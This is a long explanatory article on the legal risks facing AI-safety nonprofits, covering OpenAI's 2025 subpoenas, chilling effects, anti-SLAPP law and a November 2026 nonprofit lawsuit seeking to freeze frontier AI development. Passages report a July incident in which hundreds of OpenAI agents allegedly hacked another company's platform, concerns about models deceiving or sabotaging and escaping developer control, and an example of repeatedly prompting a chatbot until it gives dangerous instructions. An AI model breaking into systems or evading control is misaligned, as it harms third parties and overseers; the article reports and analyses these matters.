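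The Supreme Court limited this kind of liability in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which arose from a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. The Court ruled that the organizers did not owe damages for losses caused by peaceful boycotting, or for violence by others merely because they all belonged to the same movement. The organizers could be liable for illegal acts they had authorized, directed or incited. So a policy group that published a report about a data center would not be responsible if a reader later cut the fence. It would more likely be liable if it had trained people to block the gate or paid for their equipment.

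Most of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, including Encode and the Midas Project, publish, lobby or petition, so the Media Matters case is more relevant to them. Lobbying and filing briefs are the safest of these activities because the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine and California's litigation privilege protect them. A company would therefore probably sue over a published report, then try to use discovery to obtain the group's lobbying files.

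A report based on testing an AI system is easier for a developer to attack than one that mostly quotes public records, such as a history of a company's governance. Suppose a safety group asks a chatbot 500 times for instructions to make a poison, is refused 499 times, and publishes the one dangerous answer. The answer is real and may matter a great deal, since a determined criminal can also ask 500 times. But if the group leaves out the number of attempts, the developer could accuse it of misleading the public, as X accused Media Matters. Publishing the prompts and the failure rate would make that claim much weaker.

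The developer would still have to prove a loss. X could point to advertisers that left soon after the report. An AI company might be able to do the same if, for example, a school district cancelled its chatbot contract and cited the group's findings. A general argument that AI is dangerous would rarely cause such a specific loss. A company as prominent as OpenAI would probably also have to prove that the group knew its statements were false or seriously doubted them.

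A developer could also base a lawsuit on how a group got its information. People who test a chatbot usually have to accept terms of service, which may restrict automated use or attempts to bypass safeguards. Former employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, so a company could accuse a watchdog like the Midas Project of persuading them to break their contracts. The company might not have to prove that anything in the report was false. X tried this approach against the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lost in the trial court. An AI company would have a better case if it could show a loss that didn't come from the report's publication, such as the theft of a trade secret.

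The choice of court would matter as much to an AI group as it did to Media Matters. A developer could try to avoid California's anti-SLAPP statute by suing elsewhere, but it would need to show that the group had enough connection to that place. That would be easier against a national organization with staff and donors in many states than against a one-person group such as the Midas Project.

But a small group is also less able to survive a long case. Media Matters laid off staff but kept operating, while the Midas Project could not pay for even a fraction of the same litigation. It might have to close or retract its work before a judge considered whether the lawsuit had merit. X also sued Hananoki and Carusone personally, and an AI company could do the same to a researcher or director whose organization had no money.

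AI developers have reason to avoid suing over a safety report, because the group's lawyers could demand the company's own test results and question its executives, just as Media Matters sought Musk's messages. If OpenAI sued over a claim that it had rushed a model's safety testing, it would probably have to produce the records of that testing. Subpoenaing a critic in a lawsuit with someone else carries less of this risk, because the critic does not gain a general right to the company's files. OpenAI was already in such a lawsuit in 2025, so it could subpoena its critics for documents without accusing them of anything.

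## Do subpoenas and lawsuits silence critics?

OpenAI's subpoenas frightened some recipients and took up their time. Even so, Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and LASST all kept campaigning on AI during the following year. There is far less evidence about donors, sources and other groups that may have quietly decided to avoid trouble.

A *chilling effect* occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or advocacy because they fear legal or financial consequences. People use the term for several effects, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

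| Possible effect | What would show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient stops speaking or softens its criticism | Withdrawn reports, abandoned campaigns, drafts that became milder after the subpoena | The issue may have been settled, or the money may have run out |
| A recipient loses time | Records of staff hours, postponed projects | Small groups often run late anyway |
| Donors, staff or sources stay away | Cancelled gifts, resignations, refused interviews | People may not give their real reason |
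| Groups that received no subpoena keep quiet | Briefs or reports that they planned and then dropped | Outsiders rarely hear about these plans |

### Motive and effect

A company can chill speech without meaning to. Even if OpenAI only wanted to know who funded its critics, a former employee who had spoken to the Midas Project in confidence could have read about the subpoena and decided never to talk to a watchdog again.

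Tyler Johnston suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to bury the Midas Project in paperwork just before the attorneys general decided on its restructuring. In a post that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that "it didn't work", but that it might have if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated.

ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, describes SLAPPs as a misuse of litigation that intimidates critics and creates a chilling effect. This description covers both motive and effect, but a court may need evidence of only one. Proof that OpenAI had an improper purpose would help Encode win sanctions, while the associational privilege depends on likely harm, regardless of OpenAI's intent.

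### What the recipients did next

Nathan Calvin waited about two months, until Newsom had signed SB 53, to reveal that OpenAI had asked for his private communications about the bill. He said he did not want to distract from the bill. He told Goldman that a LinkedIn post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had also helped persuade him to speak. Lehane wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill.

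Calvin's silence does not quite fit the definition of a chilling effect, because the reason he gave was the risk to SB 53, not to himself. But without the subpoena, he would not have had to choose between speaking out and protecting the bill. While he waited, Californians debated the bill without knowing that a company it would regulate had demanded an advocate's messages about it.

Calvin and Johnston both criticized OpenAI again in February 2026, this time over whether it had broken SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused the company of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. Under SB 53, large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and a violation can lead to fines in the millions of dollars.

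OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The Midas Project said this rating required extra protections against deceptive behavior and sabotage by the model. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Calvin wrote that it did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

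Johnston accused a specific company of breaking a specific law a few months after insurers had refused to cover his organization. Whether or not the accusation was correct, a nervous group would probably have avoided making it.

The San Francisco Foundation also kept up its criticism. In 2025 it and another nonprofit, LatinoProsperity, led more than 50 other organizations in petitioning California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over OpenAI's plans, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. By January 2026 the restructuring was complete, and Judith Bell was criticizing the result. She said OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company, which shared all but one of their board members, were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

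The coalition behind the petition, EyesOnOpenAI, used evidence from Musk's trial to argue its case. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a May 6 press release, describes a letter asking Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. ArcaMax reported that the coalition also called OpenAI insiders' stakes in the chip company Cerebras "evidence of self-dealing".

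In their July article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) wrote that the coalition had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock offerings, to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its unusual structure to investors before going public. They also said Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company. Neither the May press release nor the July article names the San Francisco Foundation, so they are better evidence about the coalition than about the foundation.

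By July 2026, LASST had gone back to court, this time opposing Musk's AI company, xAI, with an amicus brief in xAI's lawsuit against California. The state requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI, and xAI says this violates the First Amendment. LASST compared the requirement to ingredient labels on food, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The brief is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk was behind OpenAI's critics.

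These groups may have been harder to intimidate than most. Calvin is a lawyer, and AIWI describes LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, as a litigator with more than 15 years of experience. The San Francisco Foundation is an established grantmaker. Johnston, who runs an organization with one employee, is the clearest exception.

Their public statements also cannot show what they chose to leave out. A group could keep criticizing OpenAI but drop a risky allegation from a report, or discuss strategy only by phone so that it has no emails to hand over.

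### Lost time and attention

There is stronger evidence that the subpoenas took up the groups' time, although none of them appears to have published a record of the hours it lost. Encode and Johnston both had to find lawyers, and Encode had to prepare its objection while still working on SB 53. OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston ten weeks before completing its restructuring, so even a few days of legal work would have come at a bad time for him.

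The subpoenas were also stressful. Calvin called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life". His colleague Sunny Gandhi, who handles Encode's political work, told Goldman it was "terrifying" to have a company worth half a trillion dollars come after them. In a 2026 interview that Landymore quotes, Johnston said it was "a bit scary" that OpenAI had his address and had shown up with questions.

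Bell was more worried about the public's attention. She told Field that the subpoenas were "a bit of a distraction technique", because reporters ended up writing about them instead of the restructuring. She had a point, since the argument over the subpoenas peaked in October 2025, while the attorneys general were still settling the terms of the restructuring. A reader could easily have followed the story of the sheriff's deputy without learning what the nonprofit would own.

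However, the subpoenas gave reporters a new reason to write about the restructuring. Field's article explained the groups' objections to it, and thezvi linked to their campaigns and encouraged readers to share the links. It is hard to know whether the campaigns lost more attention than they gained.

### Donors, staff and sources

No donor or source appears to have said publicly that they abandoned one of the seven groups because of OpenAI's subpoenas. None of the groups has publicly reported losing a gift or an employee for that reason. The insurers that rejected Johnston are the clearest known case of outsiders refusing to deal with a subpoena recipient.

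Sources had the most obvious reason to worry. thezvi pointed out that many people who had talked to Encode probably would not want OpenAI to read their messages, and that some were likely current or former OpenAI employees. Calvin refused to hand over those messages, but his sources could not have known he would succeed. Justice Gorsuch described a similar problem in *First Choice*, writing that a demand for donors' names can do harm as soon as it is made.

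A source who becomes afraid may stop answering messages. Johnston could notice that fewer former employees were talking to him, but might not be able to tell whether they were afraid, busy or tired of the subject.

OpenAI has also become a donor, which makes it harder to tell whether subpoenas silence critics. In December 2025 its foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, an average of roughly $200,000 each. A group that stopped criticizing OpenAI in 2026 might have feared a subpoena or hoped for a grant.

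PICO California, a network of religious and community organizations that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, accepted a $450,000 grant. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant did not restrict the network's advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that the network would stay active in the coalition.

### Groups that OpenAI did not subpoena

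Nonprofit leaders outside the seven groups told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the requests were unusual and unsettling. Robert Ross, the former head of a large California health foundation, called them "distressing" and worried about the signal they sent to other nonprofits. He had served on a commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work, so he was not an obvious opponent of the company.

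James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, predicted that the requests would be "chilling" because such a powerful company was demanding so much information. But he did not name anyone who had dropped a brief or a report.

Many groups continued their advocacy. The Tech Oversight Project, which had not reported a subpoena, accused OpenAI of "lawfare" in Field's article. At different times in 2026, EyesOnOpenAI said it had more than 50 or more than 60 members, sometimes giving both figures in the same document. Those figures are too imprecise to show whether any members left, but the coalition clearly did not collapse. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and other AI developers.

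Twenty-eight scholars and civil society groups were willing to join LASST's brief against xAI, even though OpenAI had cited the same kind of document as a reason for subpoenaing Encode. They probably ran less risk than Encode did, because LASST filed the brief in an appeals court, where the parties normally do not gather new evidence, and because it opposed xAI rather than OpenAI.

### The backlash

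OpenAI's subpoenas drew much more criticism than silencing a few small groups could have prevented. Probably the most painful criticism came from Joshua Achiam, who led the company's mission alignment team. Writing in a personal capacity, he praised Calvin for speaking up and warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Achiam compared the episode to what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis, which involved agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing the company. OpenAI changed course after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, exposed the agreements. Achiam concluded that the company could destroy people's trust just by seeming to target "the little guy".

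Achiam's post is also slight evidence of fear inside OpenAI. Jason Kwon wrote that employees were free to express their views on regulation, even when they disagreed with the company. Yet Achiam, a senior employee, thought his post might put his career at risk. OpenAI may not have been unusually repressive, since few companies welcome public criticism from their own managers.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, suspected that almost none of its employees knew about the subpoenas and said they should. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who has often disagreed with safety advocates, told Kwon that the published requests did not support his explanation.

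All this made the subpoenas a poor way to keep Encode quiet, if that was OpenAI's aim. A company considering similar subpoenas might now expect its own staff to object. But OpenAI did not apologize, and Kwon kept defending the requests after Achiam's post.

Encode also had an advantage that many nonprofits lack. OpenAI's current and former employees follow the same online arguments as Encode's staff, so Calvin's thread reached people whose opinion mattered to the company. A local housing charity could receive an identical subpoena and get no attention.

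### Surveys and case counts

Researchers have mostly studied journalists and people sued by companies or officials, rather than nonprofits that receive subpoenas. Methods also differ considerably from study to study, so the numbers are easy to misread.

An older survey by the Foreign Policy Centre, a British think tank, covered 63 journalists in 41 countries. CIMA, a center that studies support for independent media, reports that 73 percent of them had faced threats of legal action, and that 70 percent, or about 44 people, had censored themselves to some degree because of the threats they faced. This suggests that self-censorship was common in the group, but the sample is too small and spread out to show how common it is among journalists generally. "To some degree" could also mean anything from softening a sentence to dropping an investigation.

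Media Defence's newer *Journalist Impact Survey* (2026) looks more encouraging. It found that 95 percent of respondents had continued reporting after their legal case, some of them from exile. Some had also changed how they worked.

This doesn't contradict the older result, since a journalist can keep publishing every week while avoiding the businessman who sued. The two surveys also reached different people. Media Defence gives journalists legal and financial help, and its respondents were some of those it had supported during the year. A Nigerian journalist told Media Defence that their newsroom could not have hired a lawyer or continued its work without such help. Journalists who never found a lawyer might have answered differently. Calvin's experience fits this pattern, because Encode kept campaigning with help from free lawyers.

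In both surveys, journalists from many countries described their own behavior, and some of them may have faced prison or violence as well as lawsuits. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many American nonprofits would go quiet after a civil subpoena.

First Amendment Watch, a group at New York University, recorded 500 alleged SLAPPs in the United States in 2024, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (2025). Judges wholly or partly dismissed two-thirds of the cases involving the media, broadly defined (46 of 69). The dismissal rate for all 500 cases was 49 percent, which implies a rate of about 46 percent for everyone outside the media, including activists, politicians and people who had posted negative reviews.

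Jared Schroeder, a journalism professor who studies SLAPPs, thinks the figures support the argument that most of these suits are frivolous. They do suggest that many were weak. But a judge can dismiss part of a reasonable lawsuit, and about half of the cases had not been dismissed, even in part.

The database misses many disputes because it includes only cases in which a judge cites an anti-SLAPP law. A Wisconsin businessman nearly bankrupted a small newspaper with a 2021 lawsuit, but the database omits the case because Wisconsin has no such law. OpenAI's subpoenas would be missing too, since no judge considered them under an anti-SLAPP law.

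A court record also doesn't show what the defendant did afterwards. The Center for Investigative Reporting's general counsel says a libel suit nearly bankrupted it, but a table of dismissals wouldn't show that. To measure chilling, researchers would have to compare what the people in the database published before and after the lawsuit.

### How to find the people who kept quiet

Almost everything publicly known about the 2025 subpoenas comes from people who were willing to talk about them. Calvin wrote a long thread under his own name, Johnston gave interviews, and Bell spoke to reporters. They are probably among the least intimidated recipients. If OpenAI subpoenaed an eighth group and frightened it into silence, no reporter's count would include it.

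Critics who were silenced without ever receiving a subpoena are even harder to find. Suppose the director of a small charity drafts an amicus brief about OpenAI, but the board drops the idea after a member who has read about Encode asks whether it is worth the risk. No court receives the brief, OpenAI never learns of it, and the charity has no reason to publicize its decision.

Researchers could partly estimate the effect of the subpoenas by comparing groups that received them with similar groups that did not, before and after August 2025. Suppose the subpoenaed groups went from ten statements a month about OpenAI to six, while the other groups went from ten to seven. The subpoenas may then explain only one of the four missing statements. The other three could be due to OpenAI completing its restructuring that October, which left everyone who had campaigned against it with less to campaign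 about.

These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would have further problems. There were only seven known recipients, so one unusually active group could change the average. The comparison groups had also read about the subpoenas in the news, and if that frightened them too, the method would underestimate the effect.

Researchers could look for cases in which critics stayed silent by anonymously surveying nonprofit directors and their lawyers. They could ask whether respondents had dropped a brief, a report or a public statement about an AI company in the past year, and why. Anonymity would let those who had done so answer without the publicity they had been trying to avoid.

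## How much more exposed is a group that sues an AI company?

A nonprofit that sues an AI developer has to prove its own case, so the developer can ask for the nonprofit's budgets, plans and correspondence. If the nonprofit defies a judge's order to produce them, it can lose the lawsuit. Encode, which had only filed an amicus brief, apparently ended OpenAI's demands with a written objection. But a plaintiff also chooses when and where to sue, and it can demand the company's files.

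### Plaintiff, amicus and bystander

In this table, a bystander is a group that has campaigned on a subject but filed nothing in the case. California calls a counterclaim a *cross-complaint*.

| | Plaintiff | Amicus | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other side can demand | Documents, written answers under oath and testimony, without a subpoena | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | The same as from an amicus |
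| Objections that remain | Irrelevance, burden and privilege, but these are weak on anything the group has to prove | All of a non-party's objections, though the brief may make some questions look more relevant | All of a non-party's objections |
| Who pays | The group, which usually also owes the other side's court costs if it loses | The group, unless a judge shifts a significant expense to the sender | The same, with a better claim to repayment if it has little interest in the outcome |
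| Can it leave the case? | Usually, before trial, but a cross-complaint would continue | It can stop filing briefs, but a subpoena it has received stays in force | It never joined, so a subpoena ends only when it complies, the sender gives up or a judge cancels it |

A group that files an amicus brief has nearly the same legal position as one that stays out of the case. Filing mainly makes the group more visible and gives the other side a reason to ask who paid for the brief.

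A bystander that defies a court order risks contempt, but a plaintiff also risks losing its claims, because the judge can bar its evidence, treat disputed facts as settled against it or dismiss the case.

Dropping the lawsuit doesn't always end the group's legal exposure. The defendant can claim court costs, such as filing fees and the price of transcripts. It can also sue for malicious prosecution if the group had no reasonable basis for its claims and acted with malice. If other plaintiffs continue the case, the company can subpoena the group as a non-party.

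### The lawsuit of November 12, 2026

In the most ambitious lawsuit by nonprofits against AI developers so far, four groups sued seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Public Citizen is a consumer group founded in 1971, Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund focus on AI.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which OpenAI had used in its counterclaims against Musk. The law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A private plaintiff can ask a judge to order the company to stop a practice or return money, but cannot collect damages.

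Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated rounds
- trying to build AI that matches or far surpasses people
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developer could lose control of

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or use of property. Polluted water is a traditional example.

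The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the lawsuit. The other would stop them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked another company's platform. It then quotes warnings from AI executives and cites a securities filing in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

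Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that some lawyers already doubted this kind of lawsuit could work. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the groups will find it much harder to justify the court order they want. A judge could accept that AI agents have broken into computers and still decide that Congress or the California legislature should set the limits on AI development.

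Two of the plaintiffs' lawyers have been involved in subpoena disputes. As New Jersey attorney general, Matthew Platkin demanded donor information from First Choice, and his clients could now cite the resulting Supreme Court opinion to protect their own donors. Tyler Whitmer runs LASST, one of the seven groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. His work on the new lawsuit is largely confidential, but LASST's older campaign files don't become privileged just because he now represents the plaintiffs.

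No response, motion or discovery demand from the companies appears to have become public by early December. A defendant in California has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so even if the groups delivered it on the day they filed, the deadline would be December 14. The companies may ask for more time. They could then file a *demurrer*, which argues that the complaint is legally defective even if the facts it alleges are true.

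An anti-SLAPP motion seems less promising because the lawsuit mainly concerns what the companies build. The public-interest exemption might block the motion anyway, since the groups seek no money for themselves.

### What the companies could ask for

None of the companies is known to have requested any of the following. California's rules would let them try.

In California's state courts, discovery covers any unprivileged material that is relevant to the *subject matter* of a case and could reasonably lead to admissible evidence. This is broader than the federal rule that applied in *Musk v. OpenAI*. The companies could argue that a document is relevant just because it concerns the dangers of advanced AI.

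Each defendant can send each plaintiff 35 specially written questions, which the plaintiff must answer under oath. Seven defendants can therefore send each plaintiff 245 questions. A lawyer can exceed the limit by declaring that the case requires it. Requests for documents have no fixed limit. A plaintiff normally has 30 days to respond and can lose its objections, even those based on privilege, if it misses the deadline.

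#### Injury

A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court ruled that this staff time could count as a loss if the organization was pursuing a genuine mission it already had. Time spent preparing or pursuing the lawsuit does not count.

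Federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that an organization can't get standing just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. This may be one reason the groups sued in state court.

The more lenient rule still requires evidence. The companies could ask for the groups' budgets before and after the AI incidents, staff timesheets, board minutes and internal plans. They could also ask when the groups began preparing to sue, since hours spent after that date might not count.

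Irreplaceable's public plans could be used against it. One of the group's three demands is a "slowdown" that it says would prevent AI systems posing existential risks. Its *Our Plan* describes a campaign that began in 2026 and aims for binding federal regulation by January 1, 2030. A company's lawyer could argue that the group was founded to do this work, so the July incident did not divert it from anything else.

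Irreplaceable could reply that it also campaigns on jobs, electricity bills and children, and had to take staff off those subjects. It would then need records showing who moved and when. The plaintiff is also the Education Fund, which may have its own budget and program. Public Citizen should find it easier to show a diversion because it also works on drug prices, trade, elections and climate change.

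#### Funding

The companies would have a better reason to ask about money than OpenAI had in 2025. Suppose a group says it moved $50,000 from school programs to AI security, but a foundation had given it $50,000 specifically for AI security. The company could argue that the group had diverted nothing, so the grant agreement would bear directly on something the group has to prove.

This would justify asking for the agreement, perhaps with the donor's name blacked out, but not for the name of every small donor. The California Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Britt v. Superior Court* (1978), in which people who lived near San Diego's airport had sued its operator. The operator wanted to know about their involvement in groups that opposed the airport, including meetings and contributions. The court ruled that the residents had not given up their privacy by suing, and had to disclose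 only what was directly relevant to their claims.

#### Rivals

OpenAI could hardly suggest that Musk was secretly behind this lawsuit, because two of his company's AI entities are defendants. But the defendants might ask about AI developers the groups did not sue. A freeze on five developers would help a sixth, and a judge deciding whether the freeze was fair might want to know if that developer had encouraged the lawsuit. Without some sign that it had, a request for all messages with every competitor would look much like the requests OpenAI sent in 2025.

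#### Officials

States, as well as the nonprofits, have asked courts to restrain AI development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

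OpenAI might ask whether the nonprofits coordinated with these states, especially since Platkin used to be an attorney general. It might also want their messages to members of Congress. But whether an AI system unlawfully hacked a database doesn't depend on what Public Citizen told a senator. If the companies want to argue that the groups see regulation as a job for Congress, they can quote Irreplaceable's website without obtaining those messages.

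#### Former employees

The companies could ask for the name of anyone who knows facts supporting the lawsuit. If the groups plan to call a former OpenAI researcher as a witness, they cannot keep that person's identity secret until the trial.

Sources who only provided background have better protection, particularly if they spoke to a lawyer. In *Coito v. Superior Court* (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled that recorded statements a lawyer obtains from witnesses receive at least some protection as the lawyer's work. The witnesses' names are protected only if the lawyer shows that a list of them would reveal legal strategy or the results of the lawyer's own investigation.

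The groups may have little to hide here, because the opening of the complaint relies on news reports, executives' public remarks and company documents, which anyone can confirm without a confidential source.

### Should a small group sue?

The case against suing is mostly about money. Reviewing 12,000 documents could cost a group $72,000 at the rates in the earlier worked example, and a plaintiff is less likely than a non-party to recover that money from the other side. It might also have to answer different questions from several legal teams. The Media Matters case shows how expensive years of discovery can be for a nonprofit, though X brought that lawsuit and Media Matters could not drop it.

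A request to freeze AI development before trial would create another risk. A California judge who grants such an order normally has to make the plaintiff post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Five leading AI developers could claim enormous losses from even a month's delay. A permanent order after trial would not require this bond. News reports on the lawsuit do not mention a request for a temporary freeze.

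The usual reply is that staying out of court doesn't protect anyone. OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō even though they had filed nothing in Musk's case. A group that may have to hire a lawyer whether or not it sues might prefer to choose the timing and the court.

This reply is partly right, but it exaggerates the risk to groups that don't sue. More than 50 organizations joined the San Francisco Foundation's petition on OpenAI's restructuring. Even if all seven known recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas had belonged to that coalition, most of its members would not have been subpoenaed. Public Citizen called for state action against the restructuring as early as September 2024 and is not one of the seven. By contrast, a plaintiff whose case survives the opening motions will almost certainly receive discovery requests.

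Bystanders may face more subpoenas as the number of lawsuits grows. *Bot Mutiny* mentions a separate case accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. Safety groups have urged companies to slow down, so either side might seek these groups' correspondence with the companies, even if the groups have never sued anyone.

Plaintiffs also get discovery of their own, which is the best argument for suing, because a petition or open letter can't force a company to hand over records. The nonprofits could ask OpenAI for its records of the July incident and question its employees about why the company took days to discover it, as the nonprofits allege. They could also ask all five developers for safety test results.

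However, a protective order could keep much of what the groups obtained out of their campaigns. The public would then see only what came out in court filings or at trial. Reaching that stage could take years, and the lawsuit could fail before the groups receive anything useful.

A group can sometimes benefit from discovery without being a party to the lawsuit. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition used evidence from Musk's trial in its letter to California's attorney general, and the state lawsuits against OpenAI may bring out more. States also have investigators and lawyers that a small nonprofit can't match. After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious after the July incident.

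The states sued only OpenAI, while the nonprofits are trying to restrain five developers. The chance to restrain all five may be worth years of discovery to a large organization such as Public Citizen. A one-person group like the Midas Project would take on most of the same obligations but add little to the case unless it had an injury or evidence that the larger plaintiffs lacked.

### Precautions before filing

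A group that decides to sue can reduce its exposure, but it has to do much of the work months in advance.

A group can sue through a separate legal entity with its own board, bank account and email system. If the lawsuit goes badly, the group's own money is harder to reach, and a request for the new entity's files does not automatically cover the group's. The application fees are modest, but the group has to pay for two sets of accounts and tax filings every year.

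The two organizations also have to operate separately. If the same three people run both from one inbox, a judge may decide that the plaintiff controls all the messages in it. The company can subpoena the parent too. An entity created only to sue would have trouble under the Aetna decision, which requires a mission that existed before the dispute and a loss unrelated to the lawsuit.

A document-retention policy is cheaper. A group might delete routine messages after 90 days and keep contracts, accounts and board minutes for several years. This is lawful if the group adopts the policy for ordinary reasons and follows it consistently. It must suspend the policy once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and a plaintiff usually expects one before the defendant does. If Irreplaceable's staff had discussed suing in August, for example, they might have had to stop deleting messages then, three months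 before filing. Destroying evidence once a lawsuit is expected can lead to sanctions and make an honest group look guilty.

Deleting too many records can also hurt the group's own case. A plaintiff that claims AI incidents diverted 200 hours of staff time needs the calendars and emails that prove it.

Publishing the names of major donors, with their permission, would answer the suspicion OpenAI expressed in 2025. A list costs almost nothing to publish, but some donors may refuse to be named and stop giving. The group would also have trouble claiming later that those names are confidential. Disclosure may not satisfy a determined opponent. According to Michael Page, Encode's brief included information about its funding, and OpenAI still demanded a full list of contributors.

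To protect its sources, a group can build its case from public records and let a lawyer handle any confidential interviews. It should tell people before they talk that a court might order the group to name them. Some will then decline, and the case may be weaker without them. Even if the group keeps no notes, the company's lawyers can ask a director under oath who said what.

The group should also buy insurance before it plans the lawsuit, because policies usually exclude disputes the buyer already knew about. Liability insurance might help if the company files a cross-complaint, but it generally won't pay for the group's own lawsuit or for answering the discovery that follows. The group must answer the insurer's questions truthfully, including any about planned litigation, or the insurer may refuse to pay later.

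A well-funded lead plaintiff probably helps most. Public Citizen, which posted *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) on its website, has its own experienced litigators. It can share legal research with its smaller partners, organize a joint response to the companies' motions and keep going if another plaintiff drops out. In exchange, the smaller groups may have less say over strategy and any settlement.

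But the lead plaintiff cannot answer discovery for the other plaintiffs. Irreplaceable would still have to search its own files, and its director might have to testify. A small group that wants to support a case without accepting those duties can decline to join as a plaintiff and file an amicus brief later. The company would then need a subpoena to get the group's files.
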